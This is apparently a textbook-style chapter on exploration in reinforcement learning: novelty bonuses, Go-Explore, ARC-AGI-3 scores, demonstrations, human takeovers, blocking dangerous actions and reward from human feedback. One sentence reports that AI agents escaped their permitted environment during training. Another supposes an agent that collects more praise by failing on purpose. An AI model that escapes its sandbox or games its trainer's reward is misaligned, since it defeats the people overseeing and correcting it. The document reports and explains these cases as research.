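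Methods that seek uncertainty can cope better with noise because they estimate whether more data would change the prediction. Several networks trained on the random lamp will all converge on a prediction of 0.5. They still can't predict the lamp's next state, but they no longer disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses disagreement between networks as the bonus. Early in training, the networks may still disagree about a noisy source, so the agent can lose time there before it moves on.

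### Searching for different behaviours

Exploration bonuses are attached to states, but a designer can also compare whole behaviours. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) did this with a simulated robot in a maze. Their program evolved the neural networks that controlled the robot over many generations, choosing which networks to copy and making small random changes to them. When it selected by objective, it favoured networks that brought the robot closest to the goal, measured in a straight line. This reward is deceptive because several dead ends lie near the goal and the real route first leads away from it.

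Their alternative, called novelty search, ignores the goal during selection. Despite its name, it is a search for diversity, since it scores each behaviour by its distance from other behaviours in the population and in an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's endpoint and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ endpoints nearest to it. The first robots to enter a dead end score well. Once many have ended there, later robots that end there score close to zero, and selection shifts to robots that end somewhere else.

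In the easier of two mazes, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to find the goal, while search by objective, which rewarded closeness to the goal, needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Search by objective succeeded in 3 of 40, no better than selecting controllers at random, which succeeded in 4 of 40.

Novelty search did so well partly because Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour by two numbers, the robot's final coordinates. A maze has a limited number of distinct endpoints, and the goal is one of them. When they opened the outer wall, the robot could find endless new endpoints in the empty space outside, and both methods failed in the great majority of runs. The search could not distinguish new places inside the maze from new places outside it. People can make that distinction, either in advance by choosing the coordinates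 or during the search by picking out interesting results.

### Go-Explore

Bonuses can also fail to bring an agent back to a place it has only partly explored. An agent may get halfway down one passage, turn to another, and use up the bonus along the route back to the first. Its policy may then no longer be able to reach the point where the search stopped. Even if it can, exploratory actions may take the agent off the route. An agent with a 5% chance of deviating at each step completes a precise 100-step route only $0.95^{100}$ of the time, or about once in 170 tries.

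Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, separated the return from the exploration. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of frontier states, which are states already reached from which the agent can search further. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, with a preference for those that have had few visits.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, in the simplest version by loading a saved copy of the game.
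3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, and replace an old entry if the agent has found a better route to it.

Random actions are enough because they only have to cover the next short stretch. If Go-Explore picks one of its archived positions in the 30-step corridor at random and then tries a single door, it needs 930 tries on average to get through.

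The archive stores only recordings, so a second phase trains a policy that can play by itself. Training starts near the end of a good recording and gradually moves the starting point backwards. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* used the same procedure with a recording of a person. Many tasks outside a simulator don't allow an agent to load a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns a policy for returning to saved states.

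The algorithm has to group similar screens into a single state, or near-duplicates would fill the archive. The general version of Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a small, coarse greyscale picture. In another version, the researchers supplied the features, such as the character's room, its position there and the keys it holds.

Montezuma's Revenge is no longer a measure of what current systems can do, but its scores record how these methods developed.

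| Method | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no bonus | 2015 | 0 |
| Pseudo-counts | 2016 | about 3,400 |
| Random network distillation | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, coarse pictures | 2021 | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, features chosen by people | 2021 | 1,731,645 |

The usual human benchmark is 4,753. The table isn't a fair comparison because the methods had very different amounts of training and Go-Explore could load saved states. The last two rows are easier to compare because both use Go-Explore. Better features raised its score by a factor of about 40, far more than the increase from pseudo-counts to random network distillation.

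### Ten light switches

Adding a panel of ten light switches to the 30-step corridor increases the number of states from 30 to 30,720, because ten switches have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ arrangements. The agent can flip one switch per step from wherever it stands. The lights change what the agent sees but don't affect the doors or the reward.

An agent with a count bonus starts in an arrangement it has seen once. From there, flipping a switch always leads to a new state, for which the agent receives $\beta$. Opening an untried door has an even chance of leading to a new position, which also gives $\beta$. Otherwise the agent stays in the same state and receives only $0.71\beta$ for the second visit. The door's average bonus is therefore $0.85\beta$, less than the switch's. The agent can collect the full bonus 1,023 times without moving forward before it runs out of new arrangements. Looking further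 ahead hardly helps, because the next position has another 1,024 new states.

Go-Explore has a related problem if its archive distinguishes the arrangements. When the agent first reaches the eleventh position, the archive has one entry for that position and may have more than 10,000 for the ten behind it.

The noise-trap remedies don't apply, because the lights are predictable and the agent controls them. Better generalisation does help, because the bonus would then fade long before the agent had tried all 1,024 arrangements. A density model that treats the switches as independent soon rates every arrangement as familiar, and a network that predicts the next screen quickly learns what each switch does.

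But in a second corridor, the last door might open only when switches 3 and 7 are on. A method that comes to ignore the lights saves time in the first corridor but may miss the reward in the second. Until the agent reaches the last door, both corridors produce the same experience, so no measure of novelty calculated from that experience can show whether the lights matter.

The missing information has to come from elsewhere. A person who knows the building can supply it by saying "ignore the lights", which reduces the 30,720 states to 30. The features that people chose for Go-Explore also supplied this kind of information. The advice is only as good as the person's knowledge, and in the second corridor it would steer the agent away from the only solution. An agent may also bring information from other tasks. A language model's training text includes many descriptions of light switches and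 doors, so the model starts with prior information about them that an untrained network lacks.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without giving it the rules or the goal. The scores measure exploration within a test episode, not during training. A language model tested through its developer's ordinary interface doesn't change its weights as it plays. It tries actions, reads the results and reasons about them, and anything it learns exists only in its working text. A high score therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning has become better at finding behaviour that a policy never produces.

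People solved all 135 games without instructions, while every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. For each level, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

where the human figure belongs to the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes five times as many actions as that player gets 4% for the level, even if it solves it.

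The squared penalty was meant to discourage exhaustive search. StochasticGoose won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Its developer told the podcaster Tim Scarfe that it searched by brute force among the actions that changed the picture, and that its performance collapsed once the organisers scored efficiency. Like the count bonus with the light switches, it could not distinguish useful changes from other changes.

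Failed runs from spring 2026 suggest that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often tried the right actions but drew the wrong conclusions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by the two models. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by the fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by the sixth that another pours paint. It never planned to turn the container and then pour to reproduce a target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout and other games they knew, so their prior knowledge sometimes led them to search for the wrong thing.

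Scores then rose quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

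| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard or official harness | Harness with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
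| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, which explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI explains the higher score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold rather than the threefold in that title, so the two numbers may not come from identical tests. In the paint-pouring game, no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out again why it tried something, and each repeated action lowers its score.

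*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the test setup. The harness can't be the whole explanation, since Astra also set a record on the Standard harness, with 62.7%. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. On the Standard harness, its runs cost less at maximum reasoning effort (about $26,000) than at medium effort (about $48,000), because it made fewer moves when it thought more about each one.

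The December scores come from a secondary account, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), so they are less certain than ARC Prize's own September figures. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the year's open competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. According to a press release in FinanzNachrichten, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the runner-up finished 1.40 percentage points behind. Earlier in that competition, Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse. Human help can also be too specific to work on other games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

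The games are closed and deterministic, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out, so they contain no noise trap. The skill they test may also depend on what a model practised during training. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles could have rewarded exploration and rule discovery, though Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but Opus 4.8 did better on a game that mixed rules in an unusual way.

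## Demonstrations and human takeovers

In the corridor with ten light switches, the agent could not learn from novelty alone whether the lights matter. A person who can already do the task can supply that information by doing it. A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task, and it includes states that the agent might never have reached by itself. In a takeover, a person takes control from the agent in the middle of a rollout and usually hands it back once the trouble is over. The recording then shows how to recover from mistakes the agent actually makes.

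### Imitation and its limits

The simplest use of a demonstration is to copy it. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict which action the person took in each recorded state. This requires no reward and no exploration, but the agent can't improve by trying other actions and finding out whether they work better.

Copying also works badly on long tasks. A small mistake takes the agent to a state that the person never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake. If each action has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, a robot gets through 250 actions only 8% of the time. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) notes that the number of demonstrations an imitator needs grows with the square of the task's length.

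Reinforcement learning can instead use the same recordings to help the agent find a reward, after which the agent improves on the human example by trial and error. A designer can add the recordings to the agent's own data, start rollouts from states in them, or use them to train a guide policy that acts before the agent does.

### Storing demonstrations with the agent's own data

An off-policy algorithm can treat a person's recording as extra experience. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) did this with a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. One of the agent's networks chooses actions and another estimates their value, $Q(s,a)$. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality, and each update used 1,024 steps from the agent's own rollouts and 128 from the demonstrations. The value network therefore learned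 from rewards the agent had not yet reached itself.

Storing the examples was not enough for tall towers. With a reward that counted the blocks in place, the agent learned to add one block and then stopped, because another attempt might have knocked over the tower. This is a deceptive reward, even though the demonstrations showed that a taller tower was possible. The researchers therefore added a penalty for differing from the person's action $a_i$ in a recorded state $s_i$:

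$$L = \sum_{i:\; Q(s_i,a_i)\, >\, Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(s_i)$ is the agent's own choice of action. The condition under the sum is a filter that applies the penalty only where the agent estimates that the person's action is better than its own. If the person dropped a block and the agent has found a better movement, the penalty does not apply to that step. The filter sped up learning on a tower of three blocks but gave mixed results on taller ones.

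The full method succeeded 99% of the time when the only reward was for finishing a tower of three. Behaviour cloning succeeded 1% of the time, and the same learning algorithm without demonstrations never succeeded. Cloning the demonstrations and then switching to reinforcement learning also succeeded only 1% of the time, because the value network was still untrained at the switch and its wrong estimates destroyed the copied behaviour almost immediately.

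Demonstrations also change what an agent tries long before it can finish the task. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) compared an agent that had demonstrations with an otherwise equivalent agent that had none, on a task that involves pushing a block onto a sensor. Even when neither could do this reliably, the agent with demonstrations took many more actions relevant to the task.

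 Even when neither could do this reliably, the agent with demonstrations took many more actions relevant to the task.

### Starting near the end

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen use a recording of a person playing to choose where the agent starts, rather than to train it to copy the person's actions. The agent starts near the end of the recording, and the starting point moves earlier as it succeeds, as in the second phase of Go-Explore.

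If one wrong door spoils the attempt, an agent choosing at random from the start of a 20-step corridor needs about a million rollouts on average to get a reward. Now suppose that a recording allows the designer to place the agent in front of the last door. It opens the right door with probability 1/2, so it needs two rollouts on average. The designer then moves it back one step. It already knows the last door, so it has only one new door to guess, which again takes two rollouts on average. Repeating this for all 20 doors takes

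$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} 2 = 40$$

rollouts. This assumes that the agent remembers a right door after one success but learns nothing from a failure. If it also remembered the wrong doors, it would need only 30.

The rollouts get longer as the starting point moves back. At stage $k$, the agent can expect to fail once at the first door and succeed once through all $k$ doors, which makes $k+1$ door attempts. The total is 230 attempts over the 20 stages, or N(N + 3)/2 for a corridor of N steps, so it grows with the square of the length instead of doubling with every step. Salimans and Chen measured the same quadratic growth in an equivalent task, in which an agent walks along a cliff and must not fall off.

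A count bonus would also solve this plain corridor quickly. The recording is more useful in the corridor where the last door opens only when light switches 3 and 7 are on. Both are on at the end of the person's recording, so an agent that starts there can reach the reward by opening one door. When the starting point moves back to just before the person turned on switch 7, the agent is one flip away from a state where it has already learned to reach the reward, so it can learn that the switch matters.

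Like the simplest version of Go-Explore, the method works only if the designer can place the agent in any saved state, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

Learning is also slower and less certain than in the corridor calculation. Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back when at least 20% of rollouts matched the person's score on the rest of the game. An agent that picks each right door 90% of the time would get through 15 doors in 21% of attempts but through 16 in only 19%, so it would get stuck there unless it became more consistent. But if it became consistent too early, it would stop trying the alternatives it needed for the next door. They had to tune the entropy bonus carefully to balance consistency against exploration, and found no settings that worked for the whole of Gravitar or Pitfall.

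Their recording of Montezuma's Revenge covered about 15 minutes of play and scored 71,500 points. They made it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent scored 74,500 after training for two weeks on 128 graphics processors, over about 50 billion frames. But when the game repeated the agent's previous action on a random quarter of frames, its average score fell to 10,000.

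Nair and colleagues also started some rollouts from demonstrated states, but chose those states at random instead of working backwards. The results varied with the height of the tower.

| Blocks in the tower | Reward | Success without these starts | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finished tower only | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | finished tower only | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | each block placed | 91% | 73% |
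| 5 | each block placed | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | each block placed | 4% | 32% |

The extra starts helped most on towers the agent otherwise rarely finished. On easier towers they may have hurt because they filled the agent's experience with states from late in the task and inflated its value estimates. The researchers ran only two random seeds for the four- and five-block towers and one for the six-block tower, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

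### Letting a guide act first

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) shows how to start an agent near the goal without loading saved states. A guide policy, obtained for example by cloning demonstrations, controls the first $h$ steps of each rollout, and the learning agent controls the rest. Each time the pair performs well enough, $h$ shrinks, until the agent does the whole task alone.

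The guide has to reach the starting point by its own actions, so its mistakes cost rollouts. Suppose it picks the right door 90% of the time in the 20-step corridor. If it has to get through $j$ doors before the agent takes over, it succeeds with probability $0.9^j$, and the agent then needs two arrivals on average to learn its new door. The total is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{19} \frac{2}{0.9^{\,j}} \approx 130$$

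rollouts, compared with 40 when the designer can place the agent exactly. With a guide that tosses a coin at every door, the same sum is about two million, twice as many as the agent would need to find the reward without a guide. Uchendu and colleagues likewise warn that a guide trained to stand still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration.

A guide doesn't have to choose the best actions. The amount of experience the agent needs provably grows only polynomially with the length of the task, but this guarantee applies only if the guide visits every important state that the best policy visits.

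In one experiment, a simulated arm had to lift any object from a table using camera images. With only 20 demonstrations, the agent with a guide succeeded 91% of the time, while behaviour cloning succeeded 19% of the time. The same algorithm never succeeded when it only stored the demonstrations. With 20,000 demonstrations, all three methods succeeded between 92% and 95% of the time, so the guide helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce.

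Choosing $h$ at random for each rollout worked almost as well, at 89%. This suggests that reaching useful states mattered more than the order in which the agent practised from them. But Salimans and Chen found that working backward gradually was essential in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because that game is much longer.

On-policy methods have more difficulty with a guide. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that each change in $h$ suddenly shifts the agent's starting states, which can make PPO lose what it has learned. An off-policy method can reduce this effect by continuing to train on older data. Language models can get a similar head start when a trainer gives them the first part of a written solution.

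### What a takeover tells the agent

Demonstrations recorded before training can't cover mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. An earlier method, DAgger, deals with this by running the agent, asking an expert what they would have done in every state it visited, and retraining it on the answers. Spencer and colleagues note that the number of answers needed grows only in proportion to the task's length, not its square. But answering for every state is tiring, and experts tend to react late or overcorrect when they aren't in control.

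Takeovers ask less of the person:

1. The agent acts while the person watches.
2. When the person sees trouble coming, they take the controls and steer back to a good state.
3. The person hands control back, and the agent continues.
4. The system records who chose each action and uses the data to update the policy.

HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger built on takeovers, imitates only the stretches in which the person was in control. Spencer and colleagues use the other stretches too, in a method called Expert Intervention Learning. If the person watches and does nothing, the agent can infer that its behaviour is good enough. For some threshold $B$, this gives three kinds of constraint on the agent's value estimates:

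- $Q(s,a) \ge B$ while the person leaves the agent in control
- $Q(s,a) < B$ just before the person takes over
- $Q(s,a_{\text{person}}) \ge Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$ while the person is in control

If a car drifts towards the edge of a track while the agent is driving and a human takes over, the agent learns how to steer back. It also learns that the edge is worse than the middle, where the human did not intervene. In tests with a simulated and a real car, the agent learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control. The expert also had to watch while the agent drove, so the total human time was longer.

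However, a lack of intervention is only weak evidence that the agent's behaviour is good enough, because the person may not have noticed the problem or may have let the agent continue out of curiosity. A late takeover can also lead the agent to treat the wrong action as the mistake. On a robot that acts 50 times a second, a reaction time of half a second puts 25 actions between the mistake and the takeover. Once the person stops intervening, the agent also gets no signal to improve beyond "good enough".

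The RLIF method gives the agent a negative reward when a human takeover starts. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), this relaxes the assumption that the person's corrections are nearly optimal. The person then mainly has to recognise when the agent is in trouble. But someone who takes over whenever the agent does something unfamiliar would teach it to avoid unfamiliar behaviour, including behaviour that might have worked better.

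### Robots trained with takeovers

Robots especially need this help, because every failed attempt takes time and may break something. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains physical robot arms using camera images. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure to train a classifier, which gives a reward only when the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, starts the training and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

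HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and the agent's own experience separately, and draws half of every training batch from each store. It puts the person's actions during takeovers in both. A few minutes of correction can therefore influence training much more than the same amount of the agent's own behaviour.

The system succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each individual task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard. Such a result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, though a timing belt took six. Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases with a comparable amount of demonstrations and takeovers. It was also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with the system's 5.4.

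Three of the tasks show how much each kind of help contributed.

| Task | Reinforcement learning alone | With 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | Imitation only | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 0% | 48% | 29% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

Demonstrations were enough for flipping an object, where a takeover in mid-flip would have been impractical. On the dashboard task, reinforcement learning with demonstrations but no takeovers achieved nothing, even with ten times the usual number of demonstrations. Imitation did better, but combining demonstrations, takeovers and trial and error beat both.

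Luo and colleagues found that human intervention worked best when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the agent then overestimates the value of its situation. Takeovers became shorter and rarer as training went on, but someone still had to supervise, and each new task required training from scratch.

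In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied a related approach to a much larger model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. It then practised tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, while people labelled each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes took over.

A second network estimates how many steps remain until success. Training uses those estimates to label actions as positive or negative, and the model learns which actions go with each label. When the robot is working, the model always receives the positive label as input. The researchers assume that experts correct well and label every human correction positive, so the model would learn from a bad correction as if it were a good one.

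The robot trained to assemble cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. If every attempt lasted the ten minutes allowed in scoring, the two rounds would take 320 robot-hours, including 120 with an operator ready to intervene. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, when the robot folded and labelled boxes within the time limit about 90% of the time. On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

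These results don't show how much the takeovers contributed, because the main experiments don't include box assembly without them. On simpler laundry, the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time without takeovers. In another test, the robot had often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way, and 1,200 attempts without takeovers raised its success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues consider takeovers useful for correcting large mistakes and for exploration, but not for improving finer qualities such as speed. They describe the system's exploration as "largely greedy" because it relies on random variation in the policy and on people to find new solutions.

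Work from 2026 still builds on this approach. *ReF-HIL* starts each of five physical tasks with 20 demonstrations, adds corrections made with a 3D mouse and uses HIL-SERL as a baseline. *UniIntervene++* tries to reduce human supervision by having a second learning agent decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, while a person remains available for safety. The second agent then has to learn to recognise trouble, which was the person's main contribution.

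### Whether human examples confine the search

One objection to all these methods is that an agent taught by people may never look beyond what people do. The best-known evidence comes from Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself and became stronger than the earlier versions. DeepMind also changed the network and the training method, so the absence of human games doesn't explain all of the improvement, but human examples were clearly not necessary.

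But Go has two advantages that most tasks lack. Its rules provide a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games and look ahead from any position. Self-play also provides an opponent of equal strength, so even a beginner wins about half its games and gets a useful reward from the start. A robot fitting a dashboard has neither advantage. Without human help, HIL-SERL's learning algorithm never succeeded on any of the three tasks in the comparison, so the help did not replace a wider search that was already working.

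The objection is more convincing when the agent must keep imitating the person throughout training. Luo and colleagues tested a method called DAPG, which continually pulls the robot's actions towards 200 demonstrations. It succeeded 8% of the time on the memory card and 18% on the dashboard, about as badly as imitation alone. The filter that Nair and colleagues used avoids this problem by removing the pull wherever the agent estimates that its own action is better.

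Even without such a pull, a demonstration affects where the agent searches. In Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen's agent improved the route it was given by collecting diamonds that the person had missed and using a reappearing key that the researchers hadn't known about. But it didn't find a radically better route. It beat the recording's score by only 4%, while expert players had reported scores more than ten times as high as the recording's.

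A person can also confine the search by being too consistent. In *KhGRL*, Fiorini, Padalkar and colleagues study a method that lets an agent explore widely where demonstrations differ and only narrowly where they agree. If every demonstration happens to follow the same path, the agent treats that path as required, even when the task allows others. In a two-dimensional simulation, an agent with this restriction failed when an obstacle blocked the usual path. After a person corrected it in seven episodes, the system learned to allow more variation there, and the agent found a way around the obstacle. The experiment is small, but it shows that human input can widen a search that earlier human input had narrowed.

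### Blocking dangerous actions

People can also restrict an agent's exploration on purpose. An agent that learns by trial and error normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake could injure someone. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. After four hours of supervision, a second network trained on the person's decisions could take over the blocking.

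The blocker prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were simple to recognise, and it didn't impair the agent's learning. An agent without a blocker failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Once an agent avoids a danger, it stops collecting examples of it, so it can later forget to avoid it. A blocker is separate from the agent, so the agent's forgetting doesn't affect it.

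Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would require an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. Rare dangers take up especially large amounts of human time. If a blocker needs 1,000 examples of a danger that arises once in 10,000 actions, a person watching 15 actions per second would have to stay alert for about 185 hours to collect them. Restrictions on agents' actions are also needed outside games and robotics, as OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI agents had got outside their permitted environment during training.

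If a person mistakenly blocks the only action that leads to unexplored states, the harm to exploration can be lasting, because the agent can never try that action and receive a reward that would reveal the mistake.

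## Scores, advice and reward shaping

People can guide an agent even if they can't do the task or control the agent directly. They can score what it has just done or advise it on what to do next. In the corridor, "well done" after the agent opens a door is a score, and "take the left door" is advice.

A person can only score actions that the agent has tried. If the agent had ten doors to choose from at each position, a bad score for one would still leave nine, whereas a person giving advice could point out the right door before the agent had opened it.

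### How people use a scoring channel

In practice, people mix scores and advice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) studied people who taught a simulated robot through a reward signal. The participants used rewards both to judge the robot's past actions and to guide its next one.

An ordinary learning algorithm credits a reward to past actions, even when the person meant it to encourage a future one. Suppose the agent has just opened the wrong door and returned to the start. If a person sends +1 to encourage it to try the other door, the algorithm instead reinforces opening the wrong one.

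Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could also guide it, and in a second user study, learning improved significantly on several measures. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) describe one form of this guidance, in which the person points at an object on the screen and the agent takes actions that lead to it. They also note that a score always comes some time after the action being scored, and may apply to one moment or a whole sequence.

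Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people also change how they score an agent as they get to know it. For example, a trainer may stop praising a skill once the agent has learned it. The effect of the missing praise depends on how the algorithm interprets scores.

### Three interpretations of a score

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats the score as a reward to maximise. It trains a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to predict the score that the person would give to action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent then chooses

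$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

The agent maximises only the immediate score, as Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) explain in *GUIDE* for a later version of the method. The person therefore has to consider the long-term consequences of each action.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 the first ten times the agent takes the right door and says nothing the next 90 times. If the system records silence as zero, the average for that door falls to 0.1. A wrong door that received one accidental +1 in five tries averages 0.2, so the agent now prefers it and loses the skill. If the system ignores silence, the right door's average stays at 1 and the agent keeps the skill.

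If the trainer starts praising the right door again after each lapse, an agent that maximises the sum of all future scores can collect more praise by failing now and then than by performing perfectly.

COACH treats the score as a judgement relative to the current policy. As Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) describe in *FRESH*, it takes the score as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average:

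$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the state under the current policy. At the last position of a corridor where a wrong door ends the attempt, the right door is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent picks correctly half the time, $V$ is 0.5 and the right door has an advantage of 0.5. At 90% accuracy the advantage is 0.1, and at 99% it is 0.01. A trainer who gradually stops praising the skill therefore behaves as COACH assumes, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

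COACH works less well when a trainer keeps praising an action that is merely acceptable. It treats each +1 as a sign that the action is better than the agent's usual behaviour, so the action's probability keeps rising. The low baselines in the bandit experiments similarly made agents settle on an action too early.

Policy shaping treats the score as evidence about which action is right. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, write the probability that an action is good as

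$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\delta}}{C^{\delta} + (1-C)^{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones, and $C$ is the probability that any given label is correct. With $C = 0.9$, one net positive label gives 90%, and two give 98.8%. The agent multiplies $P_c(a)$ by the probability it would have given the action based on its own value estimates, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

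If the trainer stops praising a learned skill, $\delta$ stays the same, so the agent loses nothing. However, old labels also keep counting when they are no longer appropriate. If a trainer praised a clumsy action five times early on and now expects better, the trainer must give five negative labels just to return that action to neutral.

An agent that chooses doors at random gets through a corridor of 30 positions about once in a billion rollouts. If a person marks the right door good and the wrong door bad at every position, which takes only 60 labels, the agent picks the right door 90% of the time and gets through about once in 24 rollouts. The agent does much worse if the person labels only the right doors, because an unlabelled wrong door has a $P_c$ of 0.5. Its chance of picking the right door at each position then cannot exceed 2/3 until its own estimates improve.

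Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also made the agent's choice of actions depend on whether a person is watching. When supervised, the agent favours actions the person hasn't yet seen in half of its choices and approved actions in the other half. When unsupervised, it keeps to approved actions where it can. In their task, a robot pushes a cup to a target at the edge of a table. Reaching the target brings a reward of 100 and dropping the cup a penalty of 125, so an agent without guidance tends to avoid the edge.

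With a simulated trainer who watched 20 of 100 episodes, total reward over training was 44% higher than with ordinary policy shaping, but it was only 6% higher when the trainer watched all the time. A test on a real robot found no significant difference. Its final analysis included ten people, who each gave 47 to 88 labels.

### Extra reward that leaves the goal unchanged

Another way to use human knowledge is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent towards its goal. As the first corridor example showed, a bonus of 0.5 for every step forward can make walking in circles better than finishing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

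$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards of a rollout, discounting each in the usual way. The first three are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)]$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

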